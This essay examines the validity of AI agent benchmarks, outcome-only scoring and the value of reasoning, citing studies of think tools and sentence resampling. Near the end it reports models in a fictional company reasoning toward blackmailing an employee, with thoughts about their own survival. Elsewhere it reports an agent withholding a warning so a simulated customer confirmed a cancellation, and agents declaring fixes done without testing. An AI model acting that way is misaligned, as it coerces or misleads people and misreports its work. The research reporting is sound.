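An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks wants to know who will do the job well, and he can check the test against their later performance. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) contrast this with a harder case, where a tester wants to measure a quality, such as anxiety or mathematical competence, for which nobody has a fully adequate measure. Cronbach and Meehl call the assumed quality a construct. To establish construct validity, the tester has to show that the construct accounts for the scores.

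No single experiment can show that an interpretation of test scores is right. The tester works out what pattern the scores should show if it is right, then checks for that pattern. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise and fall with other signs of anxiety and be mostly unrelated to academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people take the test. If many pupils misread the questions in a maths test, a low score doesn't show that a pupil is bad at maths.

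Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can fall short. With construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses part of the ability. With construct-irrelevant variance, the score also reflects something other than that ability. This can make a test too hard, as when a history exam penalises slow readers, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test.

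Coding benchmarks have all of these faults. SWE-bench gives the agent a written issue, so it doesn't test whether the agent can find out what people want. A task is too hard if a hidden test depends on a function name that the issue doesn't mention, and too easy if the model remembers the fix. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from a test of common sense, which asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. One option is "populated areas", which a model can pick by word association without reasoning.

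Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A resolve rate of 80% can be a valid measure of how often a system produces passing patches but a poor measure of how well it reasons. To interpret the rate as a measure of reasoning, an evaluator would need evidence that the agent did the kind of reasoning the tasks were meant to require.

Many benchmark makers offer no such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models.

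| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning is contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

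Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the kind of check Cronbach and Meehl had in mind on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark should match its rank on other reasoning benchmarks better than its rank on knowledge benchmarks. In general it didn't, and a single estimated ability predicted the models' answers on both kinds of benchmark about as well as two separate abilities did.

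Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly, and model rankings by BBQ accuracy do resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

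All 56 benchmarks used single questions and answers, so the results may not carry over to agents. A general ability that raises every score could also hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge. But the study is a good reason not to trust a benchmark's label. It is also a reason for caution about replacing tests with model judges, because among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the use of a model judge predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

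### The argument for scoring only outcomes

Someone who scores only outcomes can accept all of this and reply that the score was never meant to measure reasoning. The case runs as follows:

1. Users want the result.
2. The checker recognises the result.
3. Better thinking shows up as better results over enough tasks.
4. Scoring the path punishes good methods that the evaluator did not foresee.

Therefore outcomes suffice.

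Few people would defend the argument in this bare form, but many follow it in practice. Nwadike and colleagues point out that companies routinely announce new models with accuracy figures on "reasoning" benchmarks, which count only final answers. Each premise also has a serious defence.

### Do users want only the result?

The best defence of judging agents by outcomes alone comes from Cronbach and Meehl themselves. They note that when a test is a sample of the actual work, doing well on it may be an end in itself. If a shop owner wants her broken checkout fixed, and a benchmark consists of broken checkouts like hers, she can choose an agent by its score without a theory of how it thinks.

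Other customers are paying for the reasons behind an answer. Suppose a hospital asks for a safety review of the software in a new infusion pump, and the right verdict is "unsafe" because the pump can repeat a dose after a power cut. A reviewer that objected only to the colour of the alarm light would reach the same verdict, but the hospital would then change the light and start using a dangerous pump. The reasons also matter in a diagnosis, because an engineer who knows why one server failed can look for the same fault in the others.

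The obvious reply is that the review is itself a product, so an evaluator can grade the document. I think this reply succeeds.

It keeps the claim that users want results by counting reasons as results. But grading then requires a person or system that can recognise a good reason, and a program that only compares verdicts cannot do that.

### Does the checker recognise the result?

Tests apply the same standard to every agent, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. People can also fix a test that is wrong. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some of the results exactly. The model scored 95% after these faults were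 fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold.

The example supports the premise only for checkers that someone has examined carefully, and OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro showed that many have not been. Errors in a checker can also favour the wrong agents. Anthropic describes tasks in one of METR's benchmarks where agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction failed, and so did worse than models that ignored it.

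Anthropic advises developers to look for such errors by reading the trajectories, because a failed run may contain a valid solution that the grader rejected. Cronbach and Meehl likewise advised watching people take the test. An evaluator who reports only outcomes therefore still needs the record of the run to check whether those outcomes are a valid measure.

### Does better thinking show up in the results?

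On average, more orderly work probably does go with better outcomes. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) score how orderly a coding agent's run is. The score is higher when the agent narrows its search, does what it has just said it will do, and tries something different after an error. They sorted 413,278 records of runs into ten equal groups by this score. The resolve rate rose with every group, from 54.1% in the least orderly to 86.9% in the most orderly.

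Some of that rise comes from selection, because Li and colleagues kept only ingredients that tended to favour passing runs over failing ones. An orderly run can also rest on a false assumption. And the averages hide large differences between runs that pass. On one task, two runs get the same outcome score even though the agent reached a working fix in 36 steps in one and 73 in the other, with many interrupted commands along the way.

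Tests can also fail sound reasoning and pass unsound reasoning. Suppose a program that prints a nightly report sometimes crashes because its data file is missing. The program starts at a fixed time, and on busy nights another program is still exporting the file at that time. The tests use a small imitation of the export program.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The agent sees in the logs that the export ran late on the bad nights. It makes the report wait for the marker that the export writes when it finishes. | The agent makes the same diagnosis and the same fix, but this test's imitation export never writes the marker. The report waits until the test times out. |
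| Unsound reasoning | The agent assumes that the disk is slow and adds a 30-second pause. The imitation export takes ten seconds, so the file is there in time. | The agent assumes that somebody misspelled the file's name and changes it. The report still crashes. |

The 30-second pause earns full marks but will fail on the next busy night. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem a "high-score illusion". Its score for research agents also counts efficiency and the evidence behind each claim, so it catches lucky passes. But the score is zero whenever the final answer is wrong, so sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer gets no credit.

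A hypothetical example shows how often outcomes can misrepresent the reasoning behind them. Suppose an agent reasons soundly on 70 of 100 tasks, and passes 80% of those tasks and 40% of the rest. It then passes 68 tasks, 56 with sound reasoning and 12 with unsound reasoning. It fails the other 32, 14 with sound reasoning and 18 with unsound reasoning. About 18% of its passes therefore rest on unsound reasoning, and about 44% of its failures occur despite sound reasoning.

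Now suppose a new version reasons soundly on 75 tasks out of 100. Its expected score is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, so a gain of 5 points in reasoning produces a gain of 2 points in results. In general:

gain in results = (pass rate when sound − pass rate when unsound) × gain in soundness

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many independent runs of each version:

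n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| What the evaluator scores | Old version | New version | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 68% | 70% | about 8,400 |
| Soundness, with a perfect judge | 70% | 75% | about 1,250 |
| Soundness, with a judge that errs 10% of the time | 66% | 70% | about 2,100 |
| Soundness, with a judge that errs 30% of the time | 58% | 60% | about 9,500 |

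DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so 8,400 runs would mean going through the whole benchmark 74 times with each version. Comparing the two versions task by task would take fewer runs, but still many. So better thinking does show up in results, but a developer may need thousands of runs to see a modest improvement. Scoring the reasoning directly takes fewer runs only if the judge separates sound from unsound reasoning better than the tests do. In this example, a judge that errs 30% of the time saves no runs.

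### When there is only one run

Some decisions never produce enough results to judge the advice behind them. For example, a company decides only once whether to move its customer database this weekend. Suppose that good advice on such a move leads to success 90% of the time and bad advice 70% of the time. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the advice was good should be only 56% confident after the move succeeds. A failure is more informative and should lower confidence from 50% to 25%, but the advice may still have been good and the company unlucky.

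People tend to let a single result affect how they judge a decision, even when it should not count at all. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

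Each student saw the case twice, far apart in the sequence, once with a successful operation and once with the patient's death. The average rating was 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, success raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points, an effect Baron and Hershey call outcome bias.

The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the result with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the heart case. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should not affect the evaluation, though the estimate for that group is less precise.

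Anyone who grades an agent's reasoning after seeing the test results risks the same bias. A reviewer who knows that the 30-second pause passed may well find the slow-disk theory more convincing. Evaluators can avoid this by hiding the results until the grading is done, which takes almost no effort.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a reasonable sign of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Outside evaluators are often in this position with agents whose reasoning the developer withholds, so they have a better excuse for relying on outcomes than the developer does. People can also learn about the odds from outcomes, but only over a series of similar decisions.

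A defender of outcome scores could propose rehearsing the database move a thousand times on a copy, to turn the single decision into a series. This is a good idea where a faithful copy exists, but the company will learn little from the rehearsals about how its customers would react to a weekend without service, which may be what made the decision difficult.

### Does scoring the path punish good methods?

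Anthropic's guide provides the strongest support for this premise. Anthropic found that checking whether an agent called certain tools in a certain order is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. It concludes that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

The objection is strong against fixed lists of steps. If a grader requires the agent to reproduce the report program's crash before editing anything, an agent that found the cause in the logs would lose marks for skipping a step it didn't need. Even a short list can penalize an agent unfairly. Anthropic's illustrative grader for a login fault requires a call to a file-editing tool, so it could fail an agent that made the same change from the command line.

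But the same guide recommends several ways to evaluate the path an agent takes. It suggests giving partial credit to a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. One of its sample rubrics, or written lists of grading criteria, requires the agent's answer to be based on the policy it looked up. An agent can meet that requirement by any path, including one that nobody foresaw. So Anthropic's advice is best read as a warning against prescribing the path, and it still allows checking whether each conclusion follows from what the agent had seen.

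Process scores can favour a particular style of work even when they don't prescribe a list of steps. Li and colleagues award full marks for timing when the agent makes its first substantial edit between 20% and 50% of the way through the run. An agent that spots and fixes the fault immediately, then spends the rest of the run testing, would lose some of those marks, though timing counts for only 5% of the total score.

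The bias in TRACE could be more serious. Chen and colleagues treat a new observation as informative only if it resembles the correct answer more closely than anything the agent has already found. An agent that works by elimination, as a good detective does, would get no credit for the evidence that ruled out the alternatives, and could be penalized for collecting several such pieces in a row.

An evaluator can test a process score for this fault by applying it to successful runs that used unusual methods and having experts check any that score badly. Rubrics and graders trained to score individual steps also need this test. The premise is therefore a reason to design process scores carefully, but not to abandon them.

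### What outcomes can establish

The argument does justify a narrower conclusion, that outcomes are a good way to rank whole systems when tasks are repeatable and people have audited the checker. A customer choosing between two coding products can run both on a large sample of her own tasks and buy the one that solves more, without knowing whether its advantage comes from the model, the scaffold or an advisor.

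If the winning product includes an advisor that never touches a file, the company that makes the product cannot tell from the score whether the advisor is worth its price. As with the login fix, the score covers the advisor, the executor and the scaffold together.

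## What thinking is worth to the agent that does it

An agent that works alone also uses compute to think. Whether the thinking is worth the compute is a simpler version of the question about the advisor, and a theoretical answer for ideal agents has existed since the early 1990s. To study how real agents depart from this ideal, researchers have switched an agent's thinking on and off and changed it one sentence at a time.

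### The value of a computation

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of metareasoning, which means reasoning about what to think about and when to stop. They treated a piece of thinking as an action with a price. Thinking doesn't change the world by itself, so it pays only if it leads the agent to do something better. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) restates their definition, in which utility is a number for how good a result is:

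value of computation = expected utility of the action chosen after thinking − expected utility of the action the agent would have chosen before − cost of thinking

Both utilities are calculated from the beliefs the agent holds after thinking, so advantages the agent no longer believes in don't raise the utility of the old choice.

In the login fault example, an agent gives a 60% chance that the retry path is to blame and a 40% chance that the database is, and it has time for one fix. The right fix is worth $10 and the wrong one nothing. The agent can first work through the order of events in the code, which costs $0.50 and identifies the real cause 80% of the time. If it skips this step, it patches the retry path and earns $6 on average. Following the result of the analysis raises that average to $8 before the $0.50 cost, so the thinking is worth $8 − $6 − $0.50 = $1.50.

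| Real fault | Thinking points to | Probability | Effect of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry path | Retry path | 48% | None, the fix was right anyway | −$0.50 |
| Database | Database | 32% | Turns a failure into a success | +$9.50 |
| Retry path | Database | 12% | Turns a success into a failure | −$10.50 |
| Database | Retry path | 8% | None, the fix was wrong anyway | −$0.50 |

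The $1.50 is the expected value of thinking, averaged over its possible results. The last column gives the value once the result is known, and a thought that only confirms the first choice always loses money by that measure. An evaluator who credited only thoughts that changed the action would count 56% of this agent's thinking as waste, although an agent that skipped thinking would earn $1.50 less per task.

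Some thinking that confirms a choice is wasted because it could not have changed that choice. If the agent had started out 90% sure of the retry path, the same thinking could lower its confidence to 69% at worst, and it would still patch the retry path. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of Russell and Wefald's book, lists such thinking as one of two kinds of computation to avoid. The other is computation that takes more time than its benefit justifies.

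An evaluator can tell a prudent check from an idle one by asking how often checks of that kind change an answer, and whether they make it better or worse. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two open-weight models wrote after they had already answered a maths problem. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's corrected none and made three right answers wrong. So these checks had little expected value even before their results were known.

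Better checking may be worth more. The researchers took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself and prompted it to look for the cause of its error. It corrected 43. All 62 cases began with a wrong answer, so the test didn't measure how often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a right one.

### Why one thought at a time is too short a view

The agent that was 90% sure had no reason to pay for a single thought, because one thought could not change its action, but it might have reason to pay for two. Suppose each thought now costs 5 cents and their errors are independent. The agent buys the second thought only if the first points to the database, and changes its fix only if both do. This raises its success rate from 90% to 92.8%, which is worth 28 cents, while the thinking costs about 6 cents on average.

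*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) cites a later version of Russell and Wefald's definition that allows for this. That version counts the improvement from a computation assuming the agent thinks in the best possible way afterwards. In general nobody can calculate this value exactly, so programs often use the one-step version as an approximation.

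Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the approximate one-step rule calls for more thinking, the best rule does too. The one-step rule can therefore err only by stopping too early.

They also proved that the average number of thoughts an ideal agent has is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one thought. In the first login example, knowing the true fault would raise the agent's earnings from $6 to $10, so at $0.50 per thought the limit is eight thoughts. The limit applies only to the average, and an ideal agent can spend more on a single decision than the decision is worth if the evidence stays evenly balanced. One very long reasoning trace is therefore poor evidence that an agent thinks too much, but a long average would be good evidence.

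### Thinking as a move inside the agent

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), Hanna and Corrado ask why an agent trained only to earn rewards would learn to think. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Their "thought MDP" adds an internal thought state. Ordinary actions change only the state of the world, while thought actions change only the thought state and earn no reward. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, depends on both the world state and the thought state.

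The paper's example is a row of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent walks left in one thought state and right in the other. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. An agent that starts five moves from a reward of 1 in the walk-left state gets nothing if it never thinks. If it spends one step switching thought states, the reward is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. An agent that walked right without needing to think would get 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

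Hanna and Corrado prove that the best policy in such a model never thinks, because thinking only delays the reward. They also prove that training adds a thought action only when the new thought state leads to more reward than the old one. In the example, training first taught the agent to switch thought states and then walk. After four rounds, it switched only when it was far from the reward, and after ten rounds it had stopped thinking.

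The value of a reasoning trace depends on the agent that uses it. A plan that lets a weak model succeed may be worth nothing to a stronger one that would have done the right thing immediately. Real coding agents still have reason to think, because none of them knows the right response to every bug in advance.

The model leaves out two practical concerns, that the world can change while the agent thinks and that the agent may need observations that thinking can't provide. The weather agent, for example, had to call the date tool because it could not have worked out tomorrow's date by thinking harder.

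### Switching thinking on and off

A developer can estimate the average value of thinking by running an agent many times with it and many times without. The comparison includes the confirming thoughts and the harmful ones in their natural proportions, so it estimates the value before the fact. (Subtracting another agent's success rates in the same way gives uplift, the measure of an advisor.)

In 2025 Anthropic tested a "think" tool, very close to a thought action, that let Claude write down a thought between other tool calls. According to the definition Willison quotes in *The "think" tool*, a call adds the thought to the log without getting new information or changing any data. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark τ2-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 37.0% of the time without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt full of examples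 of how to reason about airline rules. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%.

Part of the 20-point gain came from the examples in the prompt, since the tool improved the airline score much less without them. On SWE-bench the tool added 1.6% on average. Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in thinking over the separate tool in most cases.

A larger test found no consistent benefit. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made five models use a think tool before every step in the two τ-bench scenarios and a set of phone tasks, and ran each setting three times. The table gives the single-attempt success rate without the tool, then with enforced thinking.

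| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% → 59.7% | 43.3% → 35.3% | 39.3% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% → 65.5% | 44.0% → 52.0% | 46.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% → 69.6% | 50.7% → 42.0% | 24.9% → 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 41.5% → 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% → 66.7% | 45.3% → 40.7% | 38.1% → 37.1% |

Enforced thinking lowered the score in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The airline scenario is small, so eight-point swings there could be luck, but four of the five models also scored worse on the retail tasks.

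These figures don't count the resources used in thinking, which makes them hard to reconcile with the theory. When those resources aren't counted, thinking can never make an ideal agent's results worse on average, because the agent can ignore any thought that doesn't help. These agents did get worse results, so thinking must sometimes have made their later behaviour worse.

Li and colleagues found one way that enforced thinking can harm an agent's performance. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the think tool, the agent warned her that it could only cancel the whole order, and she decided to keep it. With enforced thinking, the agent considered the request privately, left the warning out of its reply, and got her to confirm the cancellation. A prompt that told agents to share such information largely fixed the problem. The customers were simulated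 and the models are now outdated, but the same failure could easily affect newer agents that keep their reasoning private.

### Choosing when to think

Much of the waste in enforced thinking comes from agents rethinking what they have already settled. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how long a piece of reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn while keeping the actions and observations. Then they had the model generate each later action four times and counted how often they matched the original action. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while other reasoning was enough for several turns.

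They used this to train an agent that decides at each turn whether to think. On four benchmarks, it used between 32% and 80% fewer reasoning tokens than an agent trained in the same way but without the choice, at comparable success rates. Giving the untrained model a think tool raised its success rate on one of the four benchmarks and lowered it on the other three, so an agent apparently has to learn when to use the option to think.

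It also matters which agent does the thinking. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands pieces of it to sub-agents that search the web, run code or read files. All of them were 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks was:

| Who thinks | GAIA (tasks that need tools) | AIME (competition maths) |
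|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% |
| Everybody | 24.8% | 55.0% |

The orchestrator's thinking cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1, so it added only 0.6 seconds to the running time. The sub-agents' thinking added 6.1 seconds and saved no calls. An evaluator who counted only reasoning tokens would therefore overestimate how much the orchestrator's thinking adds to the running time, because making fewer tool calls offsets part of the time spent thinking.

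### When thinking replaces looking

Fewer tool calls are an improvement only if the agent didn't need the ones it dropped. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that reason about what a tool would probably return when they should be calling it. They collected about 4,000 trajectories from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and found three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
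- In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent actions at once, without waiting to see if the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it predicts the outcome, without checking. An agent that declares a bug fixed and never runs the tests has skipped a tool it needed.

A model judge scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for these patterns without knowing whether the fix had worked, which guards against outcome bias. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Across the reasoning models, each additional point on this score was associated with a resolve rate about 8 percentage points lower.

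That correlation is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure, because smaller models both overthink more and solve fewer tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found stronger evidence when they ran OpenAI's o1 at low effort twice on each task and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. The resolve rate rose from 21.0% to 27.3%, and model size can't explain the gain because both attempts came from the same model.

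"The Danger of Overthinking" uses a misleading name for what it measures. At high effort, where o1 wrote more reasoning, its average overthinking score was slightly lower than at low effort (2.4 against 2.8), and it resolved 29.1% of tasks. The interface had a larger effect. Letting o1 call tools in its native format lowered the score to 1.05 and raised the resolve rate to 47.7%. So the problem was mostly a failure to use feedback, and some of it came from the scaffold.

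The effort comparison also gives a rough estimate of what thinking was worth. High effort cost $1,400 and low effort $400. If those bills cover all 500 tasks, the extra $1,000 bought about 40 more fixes, at roughly $25 each. That is cheap for a company that would otherwise pay an engineer, but poor value for a hobbyist. Prices have fallen a lot since o1, but the same calculation works for any model with an effort setting.

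Later work has mostly supported the view that the amount of thinking matters less than how agents use it. Li and Oh's group also varied the effort their agents put into the think tool and found no reliable improvement. More reasoning also did not improve agents' choices at decision forks, which are points where several directions are open and one later proves better.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, had more success by making the agent weigh its options explicitly. In their system, a controller reviews the work so far, proposes several next computations, judges which is worth running given the remaining budget, and assigns it to a worker. This is close to Russell and Wefald's proposal, except that a language model estimates the value of each computation in words. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct whole programs, the system passed 71.5% of tests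 with GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7% for a simpler controller with the same workers and budget. At small budgets, the resources used by the controller's own deliberation could outweigh its benefit. The two controllers differed in both memory and decision procedure, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

### What a single sentence contributes

On/off comparisons value thinking in bulk. To find out which part of a reasoning trace made the difference, researchers use resampling, which means rerunning a model many times from one point in its reasoning to see how the results change. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to every sentence a small reasoning model wrote on ten hard maths problems, up to the point where the model had settled on an answer. For each sentence S, the method is:

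1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with some replacement sentence T and ends in an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after S and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first batch, keep only the runs in which T differs in meaning from S. A program measures this by turning both sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them.
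4. Compare the answers from the two batches.

The formula for the last step is:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

Here p is the distribution of answers, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. D_KL(p‖q) is the sum of p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all answers x, and it is zero when p and q are identical.

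In one problem used by Bogdan and colleagues, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning initially leads toward 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, which gives 419,430 and then the correct answer. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled the trace, the share of correct answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped at sentence 13.

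For example, suppose 80 of 100 runs answer 19 when sentence 13 is present, and the rest answer 20. When a different sentence replaces it, 30% answer 19 and the rest answer 20. The importance of sentence 13 is then 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58.

Across all the problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than those that carried out calculations. This makes sense, because once the model has written a plan to convert the number to decimal, the arithmetic follows in nearly every run.

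Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace in this study had 144 sentences on average, so resampling 100 times at each sentence takes about 14,400 reruns. For a coding agent, each rerun would also need a fresh copy of the files as they stood at that point. Even with 100 runs per sentence, the estimates are imprecise, because the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 50% is about 7 percentage points.

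### Ideas that come back

If an evaluator removes a good idea from a trace, the model may generate it again a few sentences later. Suppose half the runs without sentence 13 still reach the decimal conversion, and 80% of those get the right answer, compared with 20% of the runs that never reach it. Overall, 50% of the runs without the sentence succeed. If 80% of the runs with the sentence succeed, the sentence seems to add 30 percentage points to the success rate, while the idea it contains adds 60.

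Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, correct for this by keeping only the runs in which no later sentence resembles the one they removed:

corrected importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | no sentence from that point on resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

They also count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stays away, which they call its resilience.

The correction changed the results for traces in which four models, placed in a fictional company, decide to blackmail an employee. All kinds of sentence had looked about equally important under the original measure, but sentences that planned the blackmail mattered most under the corrected one. Sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect and stopped reappearing after one to four removals.

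Both figures in the example in sentence 13 are useful. The 30 points are what the agent gained by having the idea at that moment, given that it might otherwise have had the idea later. The 60 points estimate what the idea itself was worth. The second figure needs more care because the runs in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways. For instance, a run that stops early has less chance to repeat an idea and may also be more likely to fail.

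### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

Importance has no sign. A sentence that lowered the share of correct answers from 80% to 30% would score 0.53, nearly the same as the one that raised it. To find out if a step was any good, an evaluator needs the change in the chance of success:

progress(step) = chance of success just after the step − chance of success just before it

In 2024 Setlur and co-authors proposed using this quantity to reward each step of a solution. Macar and colleagues use the same subtraction to study a model that screens job applicants, with "invite to interview" in place of success. To save computation, they use many traces, rerun each only once per sentence, and average the results over groups of similar sentences. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, pushed the model towards rejection.

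Progress scores add up to the total change in the model's chance of success, so they divide the credit for an outcome among the steps. Suppose the model starts the binary problem with a 55% chance of success, falls to 30% by sentence 12, rises to 80% at sentence 13 and ends with the right answer. The scores are −25, +50 and +20, and their sum of 45 is the final 100% minus the initial 55%. Any fault in the checker also distorts the scores. If the tests accept a 30-second pause as a fix for the missing report file, the sentence that proposed the pause will get a high score.

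The chance of success before a step is the average of the chances after all the steps the model might take there, so average progress over those steps is always zero. A high score therefore means only that a thought was better than the model's usual thoughts at that point. Judging whether the model was right to keep thinking requires a comparison with acting immediately.

### Two thoughts that do the same job

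Suppose an agent is repairing the login system that accepts both empty and null passwords. Early on it notes that null needs its own check. Later, while planning its tests, it notes this again. With at least one of the two reminders the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and with neither it succeeds 40% of the time. The reminders are worth 50 points together, but the credit each one gets depends on the method:

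| Method | First reminder | Second reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one and leave the other in place | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one and keep the idea from returning later | 50 | 0 |
| Remove one after the other, in order, without putting any back | 0 | 50 |
| Average over both orders of removal | 25 | 25 |

The first row would make a necessary idea look worthless. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle cases like this, where either of two causes is enough. The second row, the correction from *Thought Branches*, credits only the first reminder. This is because removing the first also rules out the second, whereas the first stays in the text when the second is removed. If the two are worded so differently that the program doesn't recognise them as the same idea, the first reminder gets no credit either.

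The third row follows Cheng and colleagues' procedure for shortening traces. They test one turn's reasoning at a time and carry each removal forward, so the agent always keeps one of the reminders. This is the right method for saving tokens, but it assigns credit unfairly because the result depends on the order of testing. The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It treats the reminders equally, but each added sentence doubles the number of combinations, so an evaluator can only sample them for a long trace. Scoring the two reminders as one idea takes less computation and should be enough for most purposes.

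Real traces contain plenty of such redundancy. Chen and colleagues estimated how necessary each step was to a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by replacing it with an incompatible step and rerunning the rest. On ten problems, the average necessity score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after they pruned the dispensable steps. Part of that rise comes simply from removing the lowest scores. But a low score in the original trace doesn't mean that the agent could have done without the idea in that step.

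### A model made to answer at once

Comparing thinking with acting immediately has its own difficulty, because developers train reasoning models to think before they answer. A model that has to act without thinking is in a situation that was rare in its training, and it may do badly for that reason alone.

Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right when it thinks, 30% when the evaluator forces an immediate answer, and 55% once it has practiced answering immediately. Of the 50 points it lost before practicing, 25 came from the loss of thinking and 25 from the disruption of having to answer in an unfamiliar way.

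Forcing a model to answer early can also make a thought look less valuable than it is. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded its final answer. This method entirely missed the importance of sentence 13, the decision to convert to decimal, because that decision doesn't improve the answer until the model has done the conversion. The method scored calculations highest and undervalued the plans that led to them.

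Text that a model would not have written itself causes similar trouble. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, they had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself, at the same point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

An agent may also keep thinking when its written reasoning is switched off, as Claude Opus 4.5's gain from meaningless filler suggests. Any unwritten thinking makes thinking as a whole look less valuable than it is, and can offset some of the disruption.

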